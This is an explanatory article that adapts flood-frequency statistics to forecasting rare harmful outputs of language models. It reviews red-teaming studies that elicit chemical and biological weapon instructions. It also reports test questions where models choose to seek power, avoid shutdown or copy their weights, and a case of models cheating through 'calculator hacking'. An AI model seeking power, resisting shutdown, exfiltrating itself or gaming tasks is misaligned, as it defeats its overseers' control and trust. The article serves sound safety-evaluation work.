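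A bend in the plot doesn't prove two causes. The largest of n independent Gumbel values has a 90% chance of falling within a band about 4σ wide, however large n is, so the last few points can stray from the line by chance. Ta, Valdes-Abellan and colleagues (2026), in *A New Proposal for Optimizing Maximum Hydrological Events Fitting*, propose a rule to use instead of judging by eye. They fit two straight segments with at least three points each, and accept two components only if one slope is more than 1.5 times the other in the right direction. Eight of their ten flood and rainfall records met this test. They chose 1.5 from experience, and three points are few when the top of the plot is so noisy.

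The absence of a bend proves even less. For prompt families A and B, in blocks of 1,000 random prompts, the bend appears at a return period of about 500 blocks, so a test of 200 blocks would normally show a straight line.

### Cyclones and ice jams in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has floods from ordinary storms, tropical cyclones and ice-jam releases. Murphy (2001), in *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis*, treated these as three populations and used probability-plot correlation coefficients to compare fits to each of them with a single fit to all floods together. Such a coefficient measures how closely the sorted maxima agree with the values the fitted distribution gives for the same ranks, and a value near 1 means the plotted points lie close to a straight line.

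One problem with the single fits was that a few very high floods at some stations gave the whole series a high skewness. Skewness measures how far the upper tail stretches compared with the lower one, and in the distributions American hydrologists use, it affects the tail much as the shape parameter ξ does. A few cyclone floods can therefore lead an analyst to fit a heavy tail to all floods.

At stations with little data, the single fits underestimated the cyclone component, probably because a short record may hold few cyclone floods or none. If a cyclone caused the annual maximum once in 30 years on average, a 20-year record would have a 51% chance of containing no such year, and no fit to that record could make up for the missing floods. Families A and B produce the same two errors, depending on whether the data reach past the bend.

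A companion paper, Murphy's *Estimating equation for mixed populations of floods in Massachusetts* (2001), combined the probabilities for the three populations into one equation for rivers without a gauge. The equation was too complex for the standard software, so USGS told users in its *Massachusetts* documentation to keep using the 1983 equations until it could supply a program.

### How much the choice of fit matters

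In *Accounting for Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analysis*, Barth, Villarini and White (2019) compared single and mixed fits at 43 gauges in the western United States, where atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) cause many floods. The two fits gave similar curves at 34 gauges. At the other nine, they differed notably in the upper tail, the part that matters for dams and levees.

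The differences can be much larger for droughts. Laaha (2023), in *A mixed distribution approach for low-flow frequency analysis*, examined the lowest flow of each year at 329 Austrian gauges. Summer low flows follow dry weather, while winter ones occur because water freezes. To build a mixed fit, Laaha fitted a Weibull distribution for minima to each season and multiplied the two seasons' probabilities of staying at or above a given flow. Laaha then took the flow with a return period of, say, 100 years in a single fit to the annual minima and looked up its return period in the mixed fit.

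| Return period in the single fit | Average difference from the mixed fit |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 21% |
| 50 years | 39% |
| 100 years | 63% |

The gap between the single and mixed fits grows with the return period, as the gap between test and deployment does for families A and B. The single fit gave longer return periods in some cases and shorter ones in others, but at 100 years it overstated the return period by 23% on average, which makes severe droughts look rarer than under the mixed fit. The differences were largest at gauges where summer and winter minima were about equally low. The two fits nearly agreed only where winter minima were clearly lower, as in the high Alps. Even where summer minima were clearly lower, the 100-year figures differed by at least 25% on average, because frost still produces the lowest flow in some years.

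These differences only measure how far two fits disagree, although Laaha calls them gains in accuracy. The records span at most 35 years, so nobody can check a 100-year figure against them. The mixed fit also assumes that the seasons are independent, but summer and winter low flows were significantly correlated in about two thirds of the catchments.

Simulations avoid the first problem because the true answer is known. Awasthi and Archfield (2025), in *Flood Typing and Mixed Population Study*, drew floods from two known populations and compared five methods. The single fit did relatively better when the populations had similar means and low variances. In the other three combinations of means and variances, a mixture distribution came closest to the truth. Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, reports much larger errors for a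 single GEV fit, but those errors are hard to attribute to mixing. With two floods of each type per year, the GEV estimate of the 100-year flood was off by 40% even when all five flood types had the same distribution. Some of the reported root mean square errors are also smaller than the corresponding average errors, which is impossible.

It is hard to know beforehand whether a mixed analysis will matter, as Christensen and Hayes found on the Elkhorn River in Nebraska. The need for one was not apparent there until March 2019, when rain fell on a record snowpack after an exceptionally cold February. With that flood in the record, a single distribution no longer gave a realistic fit at the West Point gauge. Christensen and Hayes then fitted snowmelt and rain floods separately. They had too many gauges to investigate every flood, so they counted all floods from January to March as snowmelt,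 including those from rain on snow. They checked 14 floods from February and March and found that two came from rain alone.

At Glendive, the mixed and single fits nearly coincided, although everyone expected ice jams to matter because one had forced evacuations in March 2014. Ice jams there produce high water levels with relatively little flow, so they hardly affect a record of flows, and the engineers had to analyze water levels as well. A severity score for model outputs can likewise hide a dangerous prompt family if it measures the wrong thing.

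### The two-component extreme value distribution

The methods above require sorting the floods by cause or season. Rossi, Fiorentino and Versace (1984), in *Two-Component Extreme Value Distribution for Flood Frequency Analysis*, proposed a distribution that can be fitted to the unsorted annual maxima. Across their 39 series from Italian rivers, skewness varied widely, and many of the largest floods were outliers under a two-parameter, single-population model.

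The derivation starts with one cause. Suppose that it produces a random number of floods each year, following a Poisson distribution with mean λ₁, and that each peak exceeds q with probability e^(−q/θ₁). The number of peaks above q is then also Poisson, with mean λ₁e^(−q/θ₁), and the probability that there are none is

exp( −λ₁ e^(−q/θ₁) ).

This is a Gumbel distribution with scale θ₁ and location θ₁ log λ₁, because λ₁e^(−q/θ₁) equals e^(−(q − θ₁ log λ₁)/θ₁). A second, independent cause contributes a factor of the same form. The annual maximum stays at or below q only if neither cause exceeds q, so for positive q its distribution is the product

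F(q) = exp( −λ₁ e^(−q/θ₁) ) × exp( −λ₂ e^(−q/θ₂) ).

This is the two-component extreme value distribution, or TCEV. Its value at q = 0, exp(−λ₁ − λ₂), is the probability of a year without any flood. If θ₂ is the larger scale, the second factor alone determines the shape of the far upper tail, so the tail is always Gumbel.

Families A and B fit this form almost exactly. In blocks of 1,000 random prompts, A has λ₁ = 1,000 and θ₁ = 1, while B has λ₂ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 3.

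Ta and colleagues fitted a TCEV with a very similar structure to annual rainfall maxima at the Alicante weather station in Spain. Its parameters imply about 6.8 ordinary events a year, with a mean of 23 mm, and one extraordinary event about every 21 years, with a mean of 169 mm. The table compares the return levels for the two components together with those for the ordinary component alone.

| Return period | Both components | Ordinary component alone |
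|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 mm | 95 mm |
| 25 years | 132 mm | 116 mm |
| 50 years | 172 mm | 132 mm |
| 100 years | 261 mm | 148 mm |
| 200 years | 378 mm | 164 mm |

The two components contribute equally at about 130 mm, which the annual maximum exceeds about once every 23 years. Below that level the second component makes little difference, but for a 200-year return period it more than doubles the estimate. These figures are based on very few events. Even the study's longest record, which covers 155 years, would contain only about seven extraordinary events at Alicante's rate.

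### For and against four parameters

The TCEV has a physical interpretation and can explain outliers without giving every flood a heavy tail. It needs four parameters, while a mixture that explicitly weights two distributions needs five to seven. Rossi and colleagues found that a version with parameters shared across all 39 Italian series closely reproduced the spread of skewness and the largest floods.

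Estimating four parameters from one river is much harder. The same group warned in *Regional flood frequency estimation using the two-component extreme value distribution* (1985) that estimates from a single series are very uncertain, and recommended pooling data across a region even for rivers with their own gauge. *The performance of the two-component extreme value distribution in regional flood frequency analysis* (1988) tested this pooling with simulations. The estimates were nearly unbiased but very variable when the data came from a TCEV, and heavily biased when the data came from a GEV distribution. Wrongly assuming two components can therefore give worse estimates than using a single fit.

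A component can only be estimated from the maxima it supplies. Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation*, call the extreme case degeneracy. If λe^(−q/θ) is close to zero for one component at every flow in the record, many different values of its λ and θ fit the data equally well. Degeneracy also occurs when the two components are identical, in which case a longer record does not help.

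They illustrate this with an artificial 100-year record modeled on the Barron River in Queensland. Both components could be identified from the full record. In its first 25 years, about eight maxima would be expected to come from the ordinary component, too few to determine its parameters, and the estimates clustered around two separate values. Family B supplies fewer than two of 200 block maxima, so a TCEV fit would have even less chance of recovering it.

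Totaro and colleagues fitted the TCEV to records of 70 to 101 years from 31 catchments in eastern Australia and compared it with the log-Pearson III distribution, a standard three-parameter choice. For the 50-year and 100-year floods, the TCEV's 95% intervals were about half as wide as the log-Pearson III's, even though extra parameters normally make extrapolation less stable. The severe component supplied more than half of the annual maxima at all but four sites, so its two parameters were easy to estimate. When the researchers split the records from three sites into halves and quarters, the severe component remained well identified in almost all of these shorter records.

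We can learn little from this result about a rare severe component, and Totaro and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to regions where the ordinary component dominates. The TCEV's intervals are narrow partly because it fixes the shape parameter of the upper tail at zero, while the log-Pearson III has to estimate a skewness, and small errors in skewness matter a lot far beyond the data. At five sites, four or more observed floods fell outside the TCEV's limits, while no site had more than three outside the log-Pearson III's. On the Boorowa River, the three largest floods on record were all well above the TCEV's upper limit. This comparison slightly favors the log-Pearson III, because its fits set aside the lowest years at 20 of the sites and so had more freedom to follow the highest floods. Totaro and colleagues leave open which intervals better represent the true uncertainty.

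Barth and colleagues found wider intervals in both tails when they used a mixed fit. They had split each record by cause, which left fewer floods to fit each distribution.

Better fitting methods do not solve the problem. Ta and colleagues gave more weight to the highest observations and tested the result on 200 simulated records. In the top fifth of the distribution, the typical error in probability was 0.015 for their TCEV, 0.021 for a GEV distribution and 0.013 for a threshold method. But they measured the error against each record's own plotted probabilities, so the test favors methods that fit the sample closely. The top fifth also begins at the five-year flood, so a small error there is only weak evidence of accuracy at the 200-year flood.

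### From rivers to prompts

A tester who draws random prompts and keeps only the block maxima is in much the same position as a hydrologist with an unsorted flood record. But unlike the hydrologist, who can't produce more cyclones, the tester can label prompts before sending them and sample any known family at will. Suppose the tester collects 1,000 outputs from family B alone. If the scores are exponential, this sample estimates B's scale of 3 with a standard error of about 0.095. Together with B's share of the traffic, the estimate gives a return level of 34.5 for a billion outputs, with a standard error of about 1.1. Random sampling would take about ten million prompts to collect as many outputs from B.

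But the labels must cover the right families. Floods have a fairly short list of physical causes, which experts can usually recognize from weather records. Prompts have no such list, and testers will miss any family that nobody has thought of, just as the engineers on the Elkhorn did not foresee the snowmelt flood of March 2019.

The most serious flaw in the comparison with floods is that users can change their prompts on purpose. Climate change also alters the mix of floods, but no one is trying to cause larger ones. People who want harmful outputs search for prompts that produce them, and they can share the ones that work. If they raised family B's share of the traffic from one prompt in 10,000 to one in 100, the return level for a billion outputs would rise from 34.5 to 48.4. If they instead found a phrasing that raised B's scale from 3 to 4, the return level would rise to 46.1. An analyst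 can't tell from past traffic which of these changes users will make.

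## Forecasting Claude's worst answers to chemical and biological queries

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied this kind of extrapolation to language model safety. They asked whether they could use a few hundred failed attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model to predict how close the most successful of 90,000 attempts would come. They generated the prompts themselves, one topic at a time, so they did not have to sort their data by cause afterwards, as hydrologists do.

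The forecast uses each prompt's measured elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful, because a single answer gives little information about a rare failure. If the riskiest of 1,000 prompts produces a harmful answer once in ten million tries, a test with one answer per prompt will almost certainly find no harmful answers. The elicitation probabilities still show how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.

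### A straight line through ten scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, and the inverse formula, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)), always gives a value between 0 and 1. A line fitted to the scores therefore can't forecast a probability above 1. Hydrologists use the same double logarithm to plot floods, but they apply it to a flood's rank in the record, whereas here it applies to the quantity being forecast.

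Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts whose score exceeds ψ. The central assumption is that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This means that the scores have an exponential tail with scale −1/a, or equivalently a generalized Pareto tail whose shape parameter is zero. Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method, since the maxima of such scores approach a Gumbel distribution. They assume the shape instead of estimating it, and they fit no GEV distribution to block maxima.

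The tester scores m prompts and keeps the ten highest scores. The i-th highest gets an estimated S of i/(m + 1), a detail that Schwarzer and Niekum inferred from a published plot. Ordinary least squares, with log S as the outcome and the score as the predictor, then gives a and b. To forecast for n prompts, the tester sets S to 1/n and solves for the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

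Jones and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before b, but the minus sign does not follow from the line above it. The last step converts Q(n) back into a probability.

For example, suppose in a test of 1,000 prompts the line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.01 for one prompt in 100 and 0.1 for one in 1,000. These points give a = −3.32 and b = −9.68, and the line continues as follows.

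| One prompt in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | −0.83 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −log p. In general, −log p falls as a power of n, so Jones and colleagues call their finding a scaling law.

Ten points determine such a line only loosely, because even the most efficient estimate of an exponential scale from the ten highest values has a standard error of about a third of the scale. If the line above still passed through 0.1 at one prompt in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.40 with a scale a third smaller and 0.70 with a scale a third larger, instead of 0.56.

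### Why the tail might be exponential

The reason for expecting a Gumbel tail is an analogy with language model training. The logarithm of a model's average loss on held-out text falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. That loss is itself the negative logarithm of a probability. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, with n in place of computing power. The riskiest prompt's score would then grow in proportion to log n, as it does when the tail is exponential.

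They offer this as intuition, and it is far from a proof, because training adjusts a model step by step, whereas each new prompt is drawn independently of the earlier ones. They also appeal to the extremal types theorem, which makes a Gumbel limit plausible for many distributions. But a Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Normally distributed scores, for example, have a Gumbel limit, but a line through their one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels overshoots the one-in-100,000 level by 0.35 standard deviations and the one-in-a-billion level by 1.7.

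The scores might also have an upper limit. If no prompt could make the model comply more than half the time, no score could exceed 0.37, and the tail could not stay exponential. A straight-line forecast would then eventually predict compliance rates higher than the model ever reaches.

### Three forecasts from one line

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Its forecast is Q(n) converted to a probability.

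The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts prompts that produce the behavior routinely. To forecast it, the tester converts the threshold to a score and reads S off the line. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, which one prompt in 54,000 exceeds. This forecast is more sensitive to error than the first. If the scale is a third too small, the forecast becomes one prompt in about 400,000. If it is a third too large, the forecast becomes one in about 20,000.

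The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once. It depends on the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities. To simulate it, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the top 1/m of the distribution from the fitted line and the rest from the test data. They then use the product formula to calculate the chance of at least one failure.

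### Nineteen topics and 100,000 queries each

The main experiment covered ten chemical and nine biological topics, including explosives, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries, all from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues removed queries that contained a key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. The simulated attackers were non-adaptive, meaning they did not learn from the model's replies.

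Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments used substitutes. One was the probability that the model replies with a particular harmful sentence written in advance, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. This misses every other wording of the same information, which Angell and colleagues regard as a limitation. They developed a way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply with less compute. Another substitute was the probability of the key word once the model has produced the start of the sentence. This probability is higher, but it corresponds to a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the model's reply.

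To test the worst-query forecasts, Jones and colleagues split each topic's queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. Each pool of 100,000 queries allows up to nine splits with 10,000 deployment queries, but only one with 50,000 or more.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. Typical queries therefore largely determine its forecast of the extreme ones.

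### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives the average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned answers, described below.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
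| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For worst-query risk, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. The share within one order of magnitude was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the result that Jones and colleagues highlight in their summary for general readers.

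The rows of the table are not directly comparable because the double logarithm strongly compresses small probabilities. Raising the score by 0.29 takes an elicitation probability from 10^(−40) to 10^(−30), but takes a probability of 0.50 only to 0.59. The fixed sentences had very low probabilities, so modest errors in the line produced large logarithmic errors, even though the average absolute errors in probability were all below 0.02. The answers to multiple-choice questions had much higher probabilities, so their smaller errors are not evidence of a straighter tail.

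Larger evaluation sets helped the Gumbel-tail method. Its average error fell by 0.68 between 100 and 1,000 evaluation queries, while the baseline's fell by only 0.08. With 100 queries, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the data, which is a large share to treat as the tail. At that size, the baseline did slightly better for deployments of 10,000 (2.10 against 2.15).

Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as deployments grow, but their detailed results do not clearly support this for the Gumbel-tail method. Its error was lower at 90,000 queries than at 10,000 for three of the four evaluation sizes. This difference may be due to chance, since the longest forecasts rest on at most one split per topic and model.

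The direction of the errors matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues forecast the level that one query in n exceeds. As with any return level, the worst of n queries exceeds it about 63% of the time, so an unbiased method should be too low about that often, rather than the 50% they use as the standard. Measured against 63%, the Gumbel-tail forecasts have a stronger upward bias and the baseline has a smaller excess of underestimates. Part of the upward bias comes from the fitting procedure. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a line fitted through ten points tends to be too high even when the tail is exactly exponential.

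For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues used the key word and made forecasts only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold. The baseline's error grew from 3.3 with 100 evaluation queries to 4.0 with 1,000. More data made its fit to typical queries more precise, but the distribution of those queries predicted the tail poorly. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts over many evaluation sets reduced their error from 0.80 to 0.38. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set, and a developer with only one set can't average it out.

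Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000 queries. They had only 100,000 queries per topic, so they sampled with replacement. A simulated deployment of 500,000 therefore contains no query riskier than the worst of the original 100,000, so the true risk at that scale is probably somewhat higher. They found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

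### Sampling whole answers

The forecasts above concern one sentence or one word. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key word anywhere. They used 10,000 queries and sampled 100 answers to each, or 500 answers to each where harmful answers were especially rare. They left out topics on which some query had succeeded at least half the time in a preliminary test.

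The highest elicitation probabilities often followed a straight line here too, with more noise. The average logarithmic error of the worst-query forecasts was 0.17. Their average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix. Assuming that the highest value seen so far would remain the highest gave a logarithmic error of 0.47 and an absolute error of 0.29. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above it in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for these predictions.

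Sampling only 100 answers per query also inflates the highest estimates. If all 10,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.01, the highest count would still be about six or seven harmful answers out of 100 by chance, so the worst-query risk would appear to be 0.06 or 0.07. The deployment sets contain the same kind of noise, so a forecast can closely match the measured maximum even when both are too high.

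### System prompts and misaligned answers

In the experiment on misaligned answers, Jones and colleagues used ordinary system prompts without attackers. System prompts are the standing instructions developers use to adapt a model to a product, such as a medical or sales assistant. The researchers generated about 100,000 of them and asked whether any would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the 107 questions, each with two options. The misaligned option was to seek power in 41 questions, to avoid being shut down in 33, and to copy the model's own weights or important information elsewhere in the other 33.

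For the worst system prompt on a single question, the average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller (0.14 against 0.18) when no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the misaligned option above 0.5, which is where a forecast is most useful. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one measure, the baseline had a slightly smaller absolute error (0.06 against 0.07) but a larger logarithmic error (0.14 against 0.10).

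The researchers note that the questions were synthetic and that a model's choice between two options may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results may not carry over to current models.

### What each line groups together

In the chemical and biological experiment, each line covers one topic and one query generator. The queries behind a line are generated independently from the same instruction, and the evaluation and deployment sets differ in composition only by chance. These conditions are close to the ideal case for the extremal types theorem, so the study largely avoids the question of whether one fit can cover several prompt families. Each of the 19 topics has its own fit, and the reported accuracy is an average over them.

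One generator can still produce more than one family of queries. Some queries may present the request as fiction and others as a laboratory problem, and these framings may have different tails. If one framing appears once in 10,000 queries, an evaluation set of 1,000 will probably contain none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set might be too small to capture the extreme tail.

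The system prompts form a more obvious mixture. Each line covers one question but pools prompts from 21 professional domains and 15 tones, with three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples. An evaluation set of 100 prompts misses any given domain less than 1% of the time, but it misses a given combination of domain and tone 73% of the time. For a set of 1,000, that falls to about 4%. The low errors suggest that pooling these groups did little harm, but this may be only because the groups had similar tails. The results are not broken down by domain or tone, so this can't be checked.

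An application to automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another, gives the clearest sign that families can differ. Jones and colleagues compared queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with queries written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, aimed at the same harmful sentences. They fitted a separate line to each generator's queries and used the lines to predict which would find the riskiest query for a given budget. In their illustrated example, Sonnet's queries were riskier when both generators wrote the same number, and their line rose faster. Haiku was still the better choice because the same money bought ten times as many queries.

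If an evaluator mixed a few of Sonnet's queries into a large pool of Haiku's, Sonnet's queries would act like family B among the prompts of family A. Separating the queries by generator avoids this problem, but the evaluator must know which generator wrote each query, and a developer has no such label for real traffic.

The forecasts identified the better generator in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that was better more often. Where the true probabilities differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues observed that their overestimates grow with the length of the forecast. This probably favors the cheaper generator, because the same budget buys more queries from it and its forecast has to extend further.

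### Beyond 100,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, using deployment sets small enough to serve as evaluation sets themselves. They chose these sizes because generating millions or billions of queries to check the forecasts would cost too much. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries and describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, three times as many as going from 1,000 to 100,000.

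A forecast can also succeed at 100,000 and still fail at larger sizes, where a rare family dominates the tail. For families A and B, a line that matched A's tail perfectly would put the one-in-100,000 level at 11.5, close to the true level of 11.7. A check at that size would almost certainly pass the forecast, but the same line is 13.8 too low at one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the forecasts. They list these as future work, along with checks on whether the chosen extreme value distribution fits each data set. The intervals would often be wide because the lines depend on only ten scores. Independent replication is also difficult because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the experiment is closed-source and repeating it would mean releasing potentially dangerous material.

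Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past traffic or a small beta test will often be representative, but recognize that attackers adapt and that users find new applications as models improve. They suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

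A later study from OpenAI shows that a mismatch between test and deployment can cause large forecasting errors even without extrapolation. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviors. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1, per 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. Direct counting also loses resolution once events become rare enough, as Eshra and colleagues note, and the Gumbel-tail method was designed to overcome this limit.

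## Offensive replies to toxic user prompts, and a password game

The queries in the Claude experiments came from one generator at a time, whereas real users write many kinds of prompts. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same Gumbel-tail method to prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. The method fits a straight line to the highest elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues had found that their own forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. On the user prompts, the typical forecast for each of the eleven models was too low for at least some deployment sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where such errors come from and trained models to make these errors smaller.

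### Three sources of error

Suppose the evaluation set has M prompts and the deployment set has N. Schwarzer and Niekum compare the forecast with the highest score in the deployment set and show that

forecast − highest deployment score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

A positive total means that the forecast was too high, which is the safer direction.

The rank term would remain even if the tail were straight, because the method has to estimate how rare the highest evaluation scores are. If scores have an exponential tail with scale 1, the highest of M scores averages about log M + 0.58, but the method assigns it the level log(M + 1). The highest point therefore tends to sit too high on the plot and pull the line up. Using the score as the predictor raises the forecast further, because it gives a steeper rise than the opposite regression whenever the points scatter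 around the line.

The rank term, measured in units of the tail's scale, has the same distribution for every model. With a line fitted to ten scores, the term's mean is about 0.8 when the deployment set is ten times as large as the evaluation set, 1.5 at a hundred times and 2.3 at a thousand times. At a hundred times, the average forecast matches the expected maximum of 4.6N prompts instead of N. Fitting the line to many more scores reverses the bias, and for a deployment set ten times as large, the mean turns negative at about 80 scores.

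This upward bias is a poor safety margin because the rank term also varies greatly between evaluation sets. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, its mean is 1.0 but its standard deviation is about 3. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly but leave most of the scatter. They show that a forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and rescales with them, can reduce the mean square of the rank term by at most about half.

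The curvature term appears when the tail is not straight. If the tail thins faster than an exponential tail, the line overshoots and the term is positive, as with the normally distributed scores in the previous section. If it thins more slowly, the line falls short and the term is negative.

The occupancy term appears when the evaluation set happens to contain no prompt of some rare, risky kind and the deployment set contains at least one. It equals the amount by which the riskiest prompt of that kind outscores all the others, or zero if it does not. Because the formula subtracts it, it can only push the forecast down. If the rare kind has share ε, the chance that the evaluation set lacks it and the deployment set has it is

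(1 − ε)^M × (1 − (1 − ε)^N).

A hidden prompt family can cause a large error even when the occupancy term is zero. In the earlier test of 200,000 outputs, about 20 came from family B, so the test did not miss the family. But the ten highest scores came mostly from family A, and the tail bends upward only above those scores. The resulting error would count partly as curvature and partly as remainder.

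### Toxic prompts from real users

The natural prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to the release of their anonymized chats, as Williams and colleagues describe. Schwarzer and Niekum used the 85,601 distinct English prompts that the collection marks as toxic. For each prompt, they computed the probability that the model's reply would begin with a token from a list of offensive words. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

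This probability is a weak measure of how harmful the whole reply would be. A reply that opens politely and then gives dangerous instructions would score low, while one that opens by quoting the user's insult would score high. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast elicitation probabilities, not return levels of severity, and make no claim about the harm of whole replies.

The experiment covered six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. Each combination of evaluation and deployment size had 200 forecasts, each from its own random draw of prompts. With 44 evaluation prompts, every model had at least one deployment size at which the median forecast was too low. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, with a median of 28 across the eleven models.

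Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The factor was 55 for the smallest Gemma model, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest. Among the Qwen3 models it ranged from 8 to 46.

These factors overstate the typical error because each comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was least accurate. An evaluation set of 44 prompts is also so small that its ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the data.

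Larger evaluation sets did not eliminate the problem. In one example, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted a line through the 50 highest scores from 250 evaluation prompts to forecast Qwen3-0.6B's highest risk among 2,050 deployment prompts. The riskiest deployment prompt had a 0.032 probability of drawing an offensive first word, but the forecast was about 0.0005, or 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this set of prompts for its large error, the ninth most negative of 40. Over 200 random splits of the same prompts, the root mean square error was 1.5 orders of magnitude.

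The greater variety of real prompts may not fully explain the contrast with the Claude forecasts, because the experiments also differ in their models, target behaviors and evaluation sizes. Jones and colleagues report how often forecasts were too low across all their settings, whereas the factors above are for each model's worst setting.

### Bent tails or missing prompt types

Schwarzer and Niekum did not split the eleven models' errors into curvature and occupancy, but they tried to do so for several other scores computed on WildChat. For those, they used 5,000 evaluation prompts, 50,000 deployment prompts and a line through ten scores. They calculated the rank term, estimated the curvature from all the prompts they had scored (about 120,000 to 600,000, depending on the score), and called the remainder the residual. Any effect of missing prompt types would fall in the residual and make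 it more negative.

The table gives the average errors in units of the tail's scale. The offensive-word row uses Qwen3-0.6B and a list of 38 tokens. "Improbability" is how unlikely the recorded reply is under that model, averaged over the reply's tokens.

| Score | Rank | Curvature | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive opening word | 0.8 | −3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Toxicity rating by a classifier | 0.8 | −6.1 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
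| Length of the reply | 0.8 | −1.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Improbability of the reply | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Taken at face value, curvature lowers the forecast for offensive opening words by almost four units, and the positive residual gives no sign of missing prompt types. However, the split between curvature and residual is unreliable. For reply length, estimating the curvature from a narrower part of the tail gives −4.7 for curvature and +5.8 for the residual, while a wider part gives +2.5 and −1.6. The total stays near 1.9 either way.

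Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the positive residuals come from an upper limit on the scores. If the highest deployment scores are close to a limit that the evaluation scores do not reach, a straight-line forecast continues past the limit and is too high. Scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which have such a limit, also produced a large positive residual of 5.7. A limit could hide the effect of missing prompt types, because the residual shows only the net of the two effects.

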